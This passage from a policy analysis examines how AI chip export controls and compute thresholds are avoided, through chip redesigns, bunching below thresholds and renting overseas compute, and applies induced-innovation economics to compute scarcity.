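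The October 2022 export rule applied only to chips that reached both of two limits, so a chip below either one was legal to sell. The first limit was a processing performance score of 4,800. The US government calculates this score by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The A100 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992. The second limit was on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives this limit as 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) in both directions combined.

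Nvidia chose to slow the links on finished A100s by blowing fuses, leaving their processing power unchanged, and sold them as the A800, according to the policy analyst Gregory Allen's testimony to Congress. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives the A800's link speed as 400 GB/s. Nvidia then made the H800 from the H100 in much the same way. CSIS gives the H800's link speed as 300 GB/s, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, says that Nvidia cut it from 900 to 400 GB/s. DeepSeek's figure is probably more accurate, since the laboratory trained models on these chips. The H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses.

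Slow links hurt large training runs, in which thousands of chips work on one model and have to exchange results, but engineers can work around them. During training, DeepSeek gave different chips different layers of the model rather than splitting individual layers across chips, which requires constant communication. It scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. It also used eight fast network cards in each server to make up for some of the lost speed.

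Former officials told Allen that the government understood by December 2022 that sales of these chips would defeat the policy. It did not change the rule until October 2023. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained that some chips outside the old limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips those limits covered.

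The new rule dropped link speed. It restricted any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more, and any that scored at least 1,600 with a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so a chip scoring 1,600 is restricted if its area is about 270 square millimetres or less. The density limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones. Sellers also had to notify the government about chips slightly below these limits and wait up to 25 days for an answer, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the changes, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*.

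Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits, as Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* describes. This time it had to give up processing power. Comparisons in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours tighter controls, imply that the H20 scores at most about 2,500, half the A100's score and less than a sixth of the H100's. But the rule didn't limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its own memory. Bandwidth often matters more than processing power for inference, the work of answering users, because a model produces text piece by piece and the chip has to read the model from memory repeatedly. IFP's *The H20 Problem* found that the H20 was 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference.

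| Chip | Limits it was designed for | What Nvidia cut | What stayed strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Score of 4,800 combined with links of 600 GB/s | Links, to 400 GB/s | The A100's full processing power |
| H800 | The same | Links, from 900 to 400 GB/s, and 64-bit arithmetic | The H100's speed at the arithmetic used in training |
| H20 | Score and performance density | Processing power, to less than a sixth of the H100's | Memory bandwidth and inference |

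The H20 was a much weaker training chip than the H800, so the second line worked better than the first. But inference was becoming part of training, because laboratories were using it to generate training data and produce the attempts scored in reinforcement learning. When IFP wrote, shortly before the April 2025 licence requirement, China had about a million H20s and had ordered 1.3 million more.

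IFP argued that the new order probably broke another rule, which barred the chips from supercomputers above a certain size. The buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres to comply. A limit on each chip does little to restrict total compute when a customer can buy a million of them. The supercomputer rule worked only if someone checked where the chips went.

The government added memory bandwidth to its measures in 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips that score under 21,000 and have less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of that chip's US shipments. These two conditions make it pointless to design a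 chip specially for China under this rule.

### Looking for bunching in training runs

Bunching is much harder to detect in training runs than in chips, because buyers can look up a chip's link speed but developers seldom publish their training compute. A test like Kleven and Waseem's would require accurate compute figures for many models, to check whether unusually many fall just below $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ FLOP and unusually few just above.

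There are too few models for this to work well. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various compute thresholds, and its median figures imply about 15 new models between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2026. If models are about as common just below $10^{25}$, one or two a year would fall within 20% of the line by chance. Four or more would fall there in about 6% of years, so even two or three developers who deliberately stayed below the line wouldn't stand out clearly. A compute estimate that is off by a third could also put a model on the wrong side of the line.

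Bunching might also look less sharp than in tax records. The EU counts compute that a developer adds after pre-training, so one that wants to stay under $10^{25}$ FLOP has to leave room for later work. It might aim for $7\times10^{24}$ FLOP and never come close to the threshold.

The US revoked its 2023 executive order in January 2025, and two models above the order's $10^{26}$ threshold, xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, came out the following month. Runs of that size take months to prepare and complete, so both developers must have committed to them while the order was still in force. The order clearly didn't deter them, but it mainly required developers to report such runs, so this is only weak evidence of how they would respond to a more burdensome rule.

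### Post-training and distillation

Developers also have reasons other than the law to train smaller models. Small models are cheaper and faster to run, and newer training methods make them much more capable. In 2025, Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind argued that these methods were weakening the link between training compute and capability.

Pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Since then, developers have greatly improved models by giving them further training in reasoning after pre-training. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built from it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, although o1 also used more compute to answer each question.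 Using the same compute for more pre-training would hardly have changed the scores.

Distillation also makes the count less informative. A small model that learns from a larger one can gain much of its ability, but the usual count includes only the small model's own training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance while using about 3% of the compute. The usual count also leaves out the compute used by reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The EU includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, but the 2023 US order did not.

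All of this can keep a capable model below a threshold without anyone trying to avoid the law. The best way to detect deliberate avoidance is to look at how training runs are distributed by size. A company that distils a model to reduce its running costs has no reason to prefer $9.9\times10^{24}$ FLOP to $3\times10^{24}$ or $2\times10^{25}$. If companies are deliberately staying under the threshold, runs should cluster just below it and be scarce just above it, and the cluster should shift when the threshold changes.

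In a middle case, a developer does the same amount of computing but moves some of it into a category that the law doesn't count. Kleven and Waseem found a similar response in Pakistan, which taxed people more heavily if more than half of their income came from self-employment. Some people shifted income between wages and self-employment to stay below half. Shifting computing in this way wouldn't leave any capability to release later, because the developer would already be using it.

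Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful as a first filter, because the most capable models will probably continue to use the most compute. But a model below the threshold isn't necessarily safe.

### How many models will cross

As training runs grow, a fixed legal line will cover many more models. To estimate how many, Kumar and Manning project the world's AI compute, assign 30 to 40% of it to training models for release, and divide that among runs of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their 90% ranges contain all the actual model counts from 2020 to 2023, although they built the projection partly from those years' data.

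| Measure | Forecast for end of 2026 | Forecast for end of 2028 | Actual counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above $10^{25}$ FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) | About 30 in April 2025; about 18 in May 2026 |
| Models above $10^{26}$ FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) | 2 in April 2025; 3 in May 2026 |
| New models that year within tenfold of the largest | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) | No comparable count |

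The 2025 counts are from Epoch AI, via Kumar and Manning, and the 2026 counts are from CSIS. The actual number of models above $10^{25}$ can't have fallen, so the two sources must have included different models. The count above $10^{26}$ is also low. The median forecast was seven by the end of 2025, but CSIS found three models five months later.

Incomplete data is a likelier explanation for that shortfall than bunching. Some developers may also have put more of their compute into experiments, distillation or serving customers than the pattern up to 2023 suggests. Kumar and Manning mention that the rules could make developers less willing to release covered models, in which case their forecast would be too high.

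The forecast also suggests that bunching would become more common below a fixed line such as $10^{25}$ FLOP. When only the richest laboratories could reach that line, almost nobody near it cared much about the cost of compliance, but more developers will care as dozens of smaller ones approach it. A line defined relative to the largest model would cover a fairly steady number of models each year, and a developer just above it could escape the duties by waiting for larger models to raise the line.

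### Whether bunching stores a jump

Bunching causes a jump only if the duty is burdensome enough to make developers hold back a lot, they have hardware to use once they are free to grow, and the line moves or disappears. Training thresholds mostly don't meet the first condition. The developer that cut its run from $1.2\times10^{25}$ to $0.99\times10^{25}$ FLOP can increase it 1.2-fold when the line moves, compared with 16-fold after the three-year cap in the earlier example. It also has no reason to leave the saved compute idle in the meantime.

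A developer could stay below the line for years and build up a larger gap, but doing so becomes less attractive each year. If rivals' runs grow fourfold a year, a developer that keeps its runs the same size would have about 7% higher reducible loss than its rivals after one year and 23% higher after three. Most companies would pay for the evaluations long before then. The developers that stayed below would be smaller ones, so their later growth would bring them closer to the frontier without advancing it.

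A threshold would work almost like a cap if crossing it required a licence that took two years to get or that regulators usually refused. Developers with plenty of chips might then wait below it. No current threshold imposes a duty nearly that heavy.

Chip limits come closer to meeting all three conditions. Crossing the line can mean losing the sale entirely, and the government has moved the line several times. The maximum score for a chip that might get a licence for China is now more than four times the 4,800 limit. But companies in China already use their H20s, so those chips are not a hidden reserve. A higher limit lets those companies add better chips as quickly as supply and licences allow.

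Buyers can build up substantial reserves before a limit takes effect. According to IFP, plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked almost six months before the December 2024 rule, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the risk of stockpiling as a reason for bringing in its 2022 controls quickly, writing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts.

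## Training abroad and renting restricted chips remotely

A developer that doesn't want to stay below a limit can take its work somewhere the limit doesn't apply. This is leakage: the movement of restricted activity to places or arrangements that a limit doesn't reach. The term comes from climate policy. If one country makes its steelmakers pay for their carbon emissions, some production moves to countries that don't, and part of the reduction at home reappears abroad. The leakage rate is the share that reappears:

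$$\ell=\frac{\text{increase abroad}}{\text{reduction at home}}.$$

If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 20 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 20%. For a chip export control, the reduction is the compute that developers can no longer get at home, and the increase is the extra compute they use abroad.

AI training can probably move abroad to escape regulation more easily than steel production can. A steelmaker that relocates has to build a plant and ship heavy goods back to its customers, whereas a developer can send its data to another continent by cable and download the finished model. Carbon rules also shift emissions abroad through prices, because when one country burns less coal, coal gets cheaper for everyone else. Chips that one group of developers can't use may likewise become cheaper for others.

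### Moving, building and renting

A company can move its headquarters out of the restricted country, as the start-up Manus did when it left China for Singapore in 2025. It can also stay and build data centres abroad, usually through a local subsidiary that buys the chips, or rent chips that someone else owns in a foreign data centre. Renting is the fastest of the three and the easiest to reverse. Smuggling is legally distinct because it involves bringing the chips themselves into the restricted country without a licence.

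For years, American export controls didn't cover renting chips remotely. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia chips lawfully, install them in Malaysia and let a Chinese laboratory train a model on them without exporting the chips to China.

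Officials and analysts knew about this gap. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* warned that companies such as Huawei could rent overseas data centres that had legitimate access to controlled chips. The AI diffusion rule would have made the gap much smaller by requiring licences almost worldwide, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

That decision also made it easier to build abroad. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese companies may have used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without the licences they needed. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance saying that the licence requirement for sales to companies headquartered in China and their subsidiaries had existed since 2023. On that reading, any such purchases were unlawful, but Chinese companies could lawfully rent the same chips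 from a Malaysian company.

### How much Chinese developers use overseas compute

The evidence for 2025 is mostly about individual companies. The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $6.8 billion on computing abroad that year and $5.5 billion on chips in China, although ByteDance disputed the figures. In November the newspaper reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a post by a data-centre contractor, reports that Chinese companies accessed more than 2,300 Blackwell chips through offshore rentals. That many chips could train a respectable model, but they must be a small part of Chinese companies' computing abroad if ByteDance's reported budget is even roughly right.

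By 2026 overseas compute was central to some laboratories' plans. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese firms dominate the market for renting chips in Southeast Asia. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reports that the Beijing laboratory Moonshot wanted more Blackwell chips for a planned model significantly larger than its Kimi K3.

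Overseas compute is in addition to the restricted chips inside China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that there are more than 1.5 gigawatts of these chips. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for 750,000 to a million chips. They are in China because controls on shipping failed, and a rule on renting would not directly address them.

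Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and US officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). The rentals needed no licence, but diverting the chips would have been illegal.

### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS extended its controls to remote use through an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. The rule is meant to make it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

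The rule applies to the supply of chips rather than to the remote connection. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China. The requirement also applies when a data centre that already has its chips starts to serve such companies, and it covers American chips inside foreign-made servers.

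"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the score that earlier chip rules used. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the line falls at

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800}\approx 760\ \text{H100s}.$$

A data centre needs fewer than half as many Blackwell chips to reach it. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need about 380 days to complete a $10^{25}$ FLOP run, the size at which the EU's duties on systemic risk begin. A laboratory that rents less than this can still fine-tune models and run experiments, but it can't train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

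A laboratory could try to rent 700 chips in each of many places. BIS anticipated this and counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those whose networks let them share resources and work as one. A training run spread over several sites would need such links. Unconnected sites could still be used to answer users' questions, since each question is a small, separate job.

The rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If it depended on the customer's own address, a Chinese company could avoid it by renting chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. A company that moves its headquarters may still escape the rule, but that is a much bigger step than registering a subsidiary.

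BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports. Computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media is also exempt. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

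| Route | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Renting from a foreign data centre | No licence for remote use | Licence for the chips if the data centre provides more than 12 million units |
| Buying chips through a foreign subsidiary | Licence required since 2023, according to BIS | Licence still required, with extra controls in five countries |
| Moving the ultimate headquarters out of China | Sales judged by the new location | The same, if the new country is not on the embargo list |
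| Shipping restricted chips into China without a licence | Illegal | Illegal |

### Objections to the rule

BIS may lack the legal power to control remote access. As Gear Live puts it, the bureau regulates the movement of things, and "a remote login is not a shipment." In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly give BIS this power, but the Senate has not passed it. The rule partly avoids the problem by requiring a licence to supply the chips. This works well against a data centre that still needs to buy chips, but less well against one that already has all it wants, since the stated penalty for continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster also consider some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge.

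Enforcement is hard even if the legal basis holds. Data centres have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, and customers can hide their owners by renting through an intermediary. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence rules. But it had strong powers over physical shipments too, and by SemiAnalysis's count 1.5 gigawatts of chips still reached China. Large rental contracts are easier to inspect than smuggled chips, though, because the data centre stays in one place outside China and its operator wants to keep buying from Nvidia.

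Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) fairly criticizes BIS for choosing the countries without giving country-by-country evidence of diversion risk or showing how much of the problem better enforcement of existing rules could have solved. Malaysia and Singapore are obvious candidates because so much of the rental market is there. The case for Brazil is less clear, although BIS may have wanted to cover a place where the business could move next. If so, the list will have to keep growing. The headquarters test doesn't have this problem because it applies in every country.

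Much of the burden falls on companies that have broken no rules. Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre, and names lenders to Southeast Asian data centres among the losers. An operator with several sites may have to keep its Chinese customers' chips separate from everyone else's. China could add to the burden. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

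American policy is also inconsistent. In January 2026 the government reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 to China while Congress was moving to restrict remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these as mixed signals about what the United States wants. If the aim is to keep control over China's compute, renting is arguably safer than selling, because the United States can cut off a rental but can't take back a chip that is already in China. This is a good argument for licensing some rentals, as long as the government knows who is renting and how much, which it had no reliable way to find out before November.

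### The first reported effects

Companies reacted before the rule existed. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that by early November Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese business. Some Chinese companies then contacted data-centre operators to reserve capacity before the law changed, according to three unnamed people in a Reuters report summarised in *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

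*B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the rule appeared, the price of renting Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip, fell and Asian data centres sought customers in the United States. Earlier in the month, B300 systems had been getting more expensive on China's black market. A new barrier between the two markets would be expected to lower prices outside China and raise them inside. American developers may benefit both because their Chinese rivals lose compute and because they can rent some of it themselves at lower prices.

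SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, that sum would rent about 120,000 chips for three years. Some of the business may have been for customers outside China, and a delayed contract may still go ahead under a licence.

The clearest evidence about the laboratories themselves is a forecast from Moonshot, which has released a major model about every six months. Unnamed sources told Reuters in November 2026 that the company expected this interval to grow to a year or more if it lost all overseas access to compute. If compute alone determined the interval, a doubling of the interval would mean that Moonshot had lost half its compute. If two of the six months are spent on work that extra chips don't speed up, the other four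 would have to stretch to ten, and the loss would be 60%. These rough estimates suggest that Moonshot probably gets at least half of its compute abroad, if its forecast is honest, though a company that wants softer rules has a reason to exaggerate.

Reuters also reported that GLM-5.5, the next model from the Beijing laboratory Z.AI, was late. Nvidia's quota or the rush for capacity might have contributed to the delay. The rule can't have caused it by cutting off existing rentals, because data centres have until February to get their licences.

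American laboratories have been making it harder to distil their models, for example by blocking suspicious accounts, and Reuters described this crackdown as a second threat to Chinese developers. Losing rented chips means smaller training runs and fewer experiments, while safeguards against distillation take away a cheap source of good training data and affect a laboratory with plenty of chips just as much.

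The best test would be to compare laboratories rather than rely on one late model in November. Those that train mainly in China would be little affected by the November rule but are fully exposed to the safeguards. If only the laboratories that rent abroad fall behind in 2027, the rule is the likelier cause. If all of them slow down together, the safeguards or some shared problem would explain it better.

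### A unilateral cap at home

Export controls leak because the restricted country wants the compute and other countries are willing to supply it. A country that capped its own developers would face a similar problem. Belrose predicted in 2023 that if only some countries paused, the least cautious researchers would emigrate and illegal laboratories would use hardware abroad. Chinese laboratories have since shown that training in foreign data centres is practical.

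How many developers would leave depends on the country and on how it wrote the cap. If the US capped only training runs inside its borders, training would start moving abroad almost at once, since American companies already have data centres there. If it capped every company with American headquarters, wherever the company trains, much less training would escape the cap. A company would have to move its headquarters and persuade its staff and investors to follow, and the US government could then refuse it chips. Few large laboratories would find this worthwhile to avoid a cap of two or three years, though individual researchers could leave far more easily.

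A country that doesn't control the supply of chips has less power to stop its developers from training abroad. It can still set conditions for selling models in its market, as the EU does. These apply wherever the model was trained, so a company that wants European customers can't avoid them by moving a training run to Texas.

Progress by a foreign rival isn't leakage if it would have happened anyway, but it could still end the cap. Suppose the capped country starts with ten times its rival's effective compute, and algorithms improve equally fast in both. The rival then catches up once its training runs have grown tenfold. If its runs grow by a factor $c$ each year, this takes

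$$t=\frac{\ln 10}{\ln c}\ \text{years}.$$

A rival whose training runs grow fourfold a year catches up in 20 months, or in 40 if export controls hold that growth to twofold. Chip controls could thus give a country more time to maintain its own cap, but its unused capacity would keep growing during that time. If its chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example, repealing the cap would let its developers increase their runs almost fivefold after 20 months and 21-fold after 40.

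Legislators would probably lift a cap before the rival caught up. Many people support AI development mainly because they don't want to fall behind China, so one impressive Chinese model might be enough to end the cap. Supporters of a cap can reply that the stored capacity is a reason not to panic, because a country that can multiply its training runs within months can safely let a rival come close. This is reasonable, but it assumes that politicians will be reassured by chips that are currently being used to serve customers. It also requires good information about the rival, because a secret lead could become too large to reverse before anyone noticed it. An agreement covering both countries would remove most of this pressure.

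### What leakage does to an overhang

Leakage makes a later jump smaller because developers are already using some of the compute the limit would have denied them. Suppose a Chinese laboratory would have 100 units of compute without export controls and has 30 at home with them. If it can't rent abroad, lifting the controls lets it increase its training runs 3.3-fold. If it rents 40 units abroad, it recovers 40 of the 70 units it lost, a leakage rate of 57%, and lifting the controls gives it only a 1.4-fold increase. But the controls have also achieved much less, since the laboratory has been training with 70 units instead of 30.

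If the United States then stops the rentals, the laboratory falls from 70 units to 30. It keeps the engineers who can manage a 70-unit run, the software they wrote for it and the plans for the next model. This creates a new regional overhang, because the laboratory could more than double the size of its runs almost immediately if it regained access soon afterwards.

A laboratory that had never rented abroad would also have 30 units, and it would gain as much compute if access returned. But it would first have to learn how to run larger training jobs, so its progress would look more like the resumption model. The laboratory that lost its rentals late has already learned this and would catch up faster. In this respect, the 18 months between the end of the diffusion rule and the November 2026 rule hurt the United States, because Chinese laboratories gained experience on chips that the US government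 later decided they shouldn't have.

This overhang shrinks over time. The data centres are already looking for other customers, and once an American company has signed a three-year contract for the chips, a Chinese laboratory can't get them back by obtaining a licence. The laboratory's engineers may also leave, and its plans will go out of date. The risk of a sudden rebound is therefore highest in the first year or so after a cut-off. American policy has reversed that quickly before, as with the H20 in 2025.

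## When scarcity of an input encourages invention

A developer that can't buy or rent enough chips can try to get more out of the ones it has. Many people expect this to work, and conclude that limits on compute speed up the invention of better algorithms. They often cite DeepSeek as proof. The idea that scarcity encourages invention is much older than AI, and economists have looked for evidence of it in the history of labour, cotton and energy.

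John Hicks gave the idea, which economists now call induced innovation, its standard form in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He argued that a change in the relative prices of inputs leads to inventions "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". A factor is an input to production, such as labour, land or machinery. Hicks thought this explained why so many European inventions had saved labour, since capital had been growing faster than the workforce for centuries.

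### The objection that firms want to cut any cost

By the 1960s many economists thought Hicks had made a mistake. *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) quotes W. E. G. Salter's argument that a business owner wants to reduce total costs and doesn't care which cost falls. If wages rise, an invention that saves machinery is as welcome as one that saves labour. Firms in a competitive market also hire each input until the last unit adds only as much as it costs, so at the margin all inputs are equally good value. Firms do buy more machines when wages rise, but buying existing machines is substitution rather than invention.

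One reply is that the same percentage saving is worth more on a larger bill. Suppose a laboratory spends \$60 million on compute and \$40 million on staff. A method that saves 10% of the compute is worth \$6 million, and one that saves 10% of staff time is worth \$4 million. If both are equally hard to find, the laboratory should look for the first. But this supports Hicks's argument only if a higher price makes the bill larger. A laboratory facing higher chip prices will also buy fewer chips, and its total spending on them might fall.

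Rosenberg replied differently, arguing that the wish to cut costs is always present and so can't explain why engineers work on one problem at a particular time and ignore another. He thought they mostly work on bottlenecks. In 1900, a new steel for cutting tools let lathes cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a maximum of about 20. Existing lathes couldn't stand the strain, so their makers had to redesign the other parts. DeepSeek's work on the slow links of its H800 chips fits this pattern. Rosenberg admitted that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on anyone's share of costs.

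### The price effect and the market-size effect

In *Directed Technical Change* (2001), Acemoglu models inventors as businesses that develop tools to work with a particular input and sell them to whoever uses it. When the input becomes scarce, goods made with it become more expensive, so a tool that helps to make them is worth more (the price effect). But there is also less of the input for the tool to work with, so inventors sell fewer tools (the market-size effect).

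In the model, the value of a new design for input $i$ is

$$V_i \propto p_i^{1/\alpha}\, Z_i,$$

where $Z_i$ is the quantity of the input, $p_i$ is the price of the goods made with it, and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the quantity halves, the design becomes more valuable only if the price term more than doubles.

Which effect is stronger depends on how easily users can replace the scarce input. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the supply of compute halves while the supply of researchers and the technology stay the same, the price of compute relative to researchers rises by a factor of $2^{1/\sigma}$.

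If $\sigma$ is 0.5, compute is hard to replace and its relative price quadruples. Laboratories double their spending on compute relative to researchers, and inventors turn towards making compute go further. If $\sigma$ is 2, compute is easy to replace and its relative price rises by only 41%. Relative spending on compute falls by 29%, and inventors turn towards making researchers more productive. Hicks's prediction therefore holds only when the scarce input is hard to replace.

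### When scarcity leads to more advanced technology

Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, asks whether scarcity makes technology more advanced overall, rather than just changing the direction of invention. Historians had often argued that it did. H. J. Habakkuk, for example, credited America's rapid progress in the 19th century to its shortage of workers. But in most standard growth models, a shortage of workers slows progress.

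Let output be $G(L,Z,\theta)$, where $L$ is labour, $Z$ stands for the other inputs and $\theta$ is the level of technology. A single company develops the technology at a cost $c(\theta)$ and sells it to many competing producers. Acemoglu shows that the company chooses the $\theta$ that maximises $G(L,Z,\theta)-c(\theta)$. It keeps improving the technology until the next improvement would cost as much as it adds, which gives $\partial G/\partial\theta=c'(\theta)$. Differentiating this condition with respect to $L$ gives

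$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dL}=\frac{\partial^2 G/\partial L\,\partial\theta}{c''(\theta)-\partial^2 G/\partial\theta^2}.$$

The model assumes that each improvement costs more than the last and adds no more to output, so the denominator is positive. The sign therefore depends on the numerator, which is the effect of better technology on the marginal product of labour (what one more unit of labour adds to output). A fall in $L$ raises $\theta^*$, so scarcity encourages technical advance, if advances lower this marginal product, and scarcity discourages technical advance if they raise it. The theorem also covers several technologies, as long as progress in one doesn't make progress in another less worthwhile.

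Acemoglu calls technology "strongly labor saving" if it reduces what an extra worker adds to output, and "strongly labor complementary" if it increases it. The same mathematics applies to other inputs. Good insulation reduces the benefit of another litre of heating oil, so a shortage of oil makes insulation more attractive. But a shortage of weavers makes it less worthwhile to develop a faster loom, because the loom increases what a weaver makes in another hour. Technology tends to be labour saving in models where machines take over workers' tasks. It is always labour complementary in the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard choice in economics that multiplies fixed powers of the inputs.

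More advanced technology doesn't necessarily mean more output. In one of Acemoglu's examples, a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5 and cuts employment by almost half. Technology improves from 0.75 to 0.80 on the model's scale, but output can rise or fall, depending on how much of the new technology's benefit goes to others instead of its developer.

In a perfectly competitive economy where firms choose their own technology, small changes in technology induced by scarcity bring almost no gain, because each firm has already chosen the technology that suits it best. Scarcity can bring a gain only if inventors were doing too little beforehand, for example because others benefit from their work without paying. This could well be true of AI laboratories that publish their methods. But a laboratory that keeps its methods to itself does not gain from a chip shortage in this way, because it could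 already have invented any method that was worth inventing when chips were plentiful.

### A worked illustration with compute

The theorem applies to any input, so compute can take the place of labour in an illustration. Let $C$ be a laboratory's training compute and $A$ its algorithmic efficiency, so that effective compute is $x=AC$. Let $g(x)$ be the value of the resulting model to the laboratory. Then

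$$\frac{\partial^2 g(AC)}{\partial A\,\partial C}=g'(x)+x\,g''(x).$$

This expression is also the derivative of $x\,g'(x)$, which measures the benefit of a given percentage increase in effective compute. If that benefit shrinks as models get larger, the expression is negative, and a shortage of compute encourages research on efficiency. If the benefit grows, a shortage discourages such research.

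The table gives the result for several forms of $g$. The last column shows how the value of doubling algorithmic efficiency changes when the laboratory loses 90% of its compute.

| Value of the model, $g(x)$ | $g'(x)+x\,g''(x)$ | Effect of scarcity on efficiency research | Value of doubling efficiency after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm: $\ln x$ | $0$ | None | Unchanged |
| Power-law fall in loss: $-x^{-0.05}$ | $-0.0025\,x^{-1.05}$ | Encourages | 12% higher |
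| Power of effective compute: $x^{0.5}$ | $0.25\,x^{-0.5}$ | Discourages | 68% lower |
| Levelling off, $x/(1+x)$, with $x$ falling from 10 to 1 | $(1-x)/(1+x)^3$ | Encourages | 3.8 times as high |
| The same, with $x$ falling from 1 to 0.1 | $(1-x)/(1+x)^3$ | Discourages | 55% lower |

In all these cases, each extra FLOP eventually adds less than the last, but scarcity encourages efficiency research only if returns diminish faster than logarithmically. If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of effective compute is worth the same, so scarcity doesn't change the incentive to do efficiency research.

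The second row uses the same exponent as the earlier example of a training run just below a threshold. If a laboratory cares only about loss, scarcity encourages efficiency research only slightly. Suppose a laboratory with all its compute would make its algorithms ten times as efficient, and the cost of each further doubling rises in proportion to the doublings already achieved. With a tenth of the compute, it would make them about 13 times as efficient. Its effective compute would still be almost eight times lower than if it had kept all its chips.

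Most laboratories care about lowering loss only because customers pay for the work a better model can do. The value of that work may rise steeply as a model becomes reliable enough to use, then level off once it is good enough. The last two rows imitate this pattern. A laboratory whose translation model already satisfies its users has a strong reason to deliver the same quality with fewer chips. A laboratory whose agents don't quite work yet might conclude that better algorithms wouldn't get it to a useful product without more compute. If customers mostly choose the best available model, falling behind further reduces the reward for efficiency research, unless that research can close the gap.

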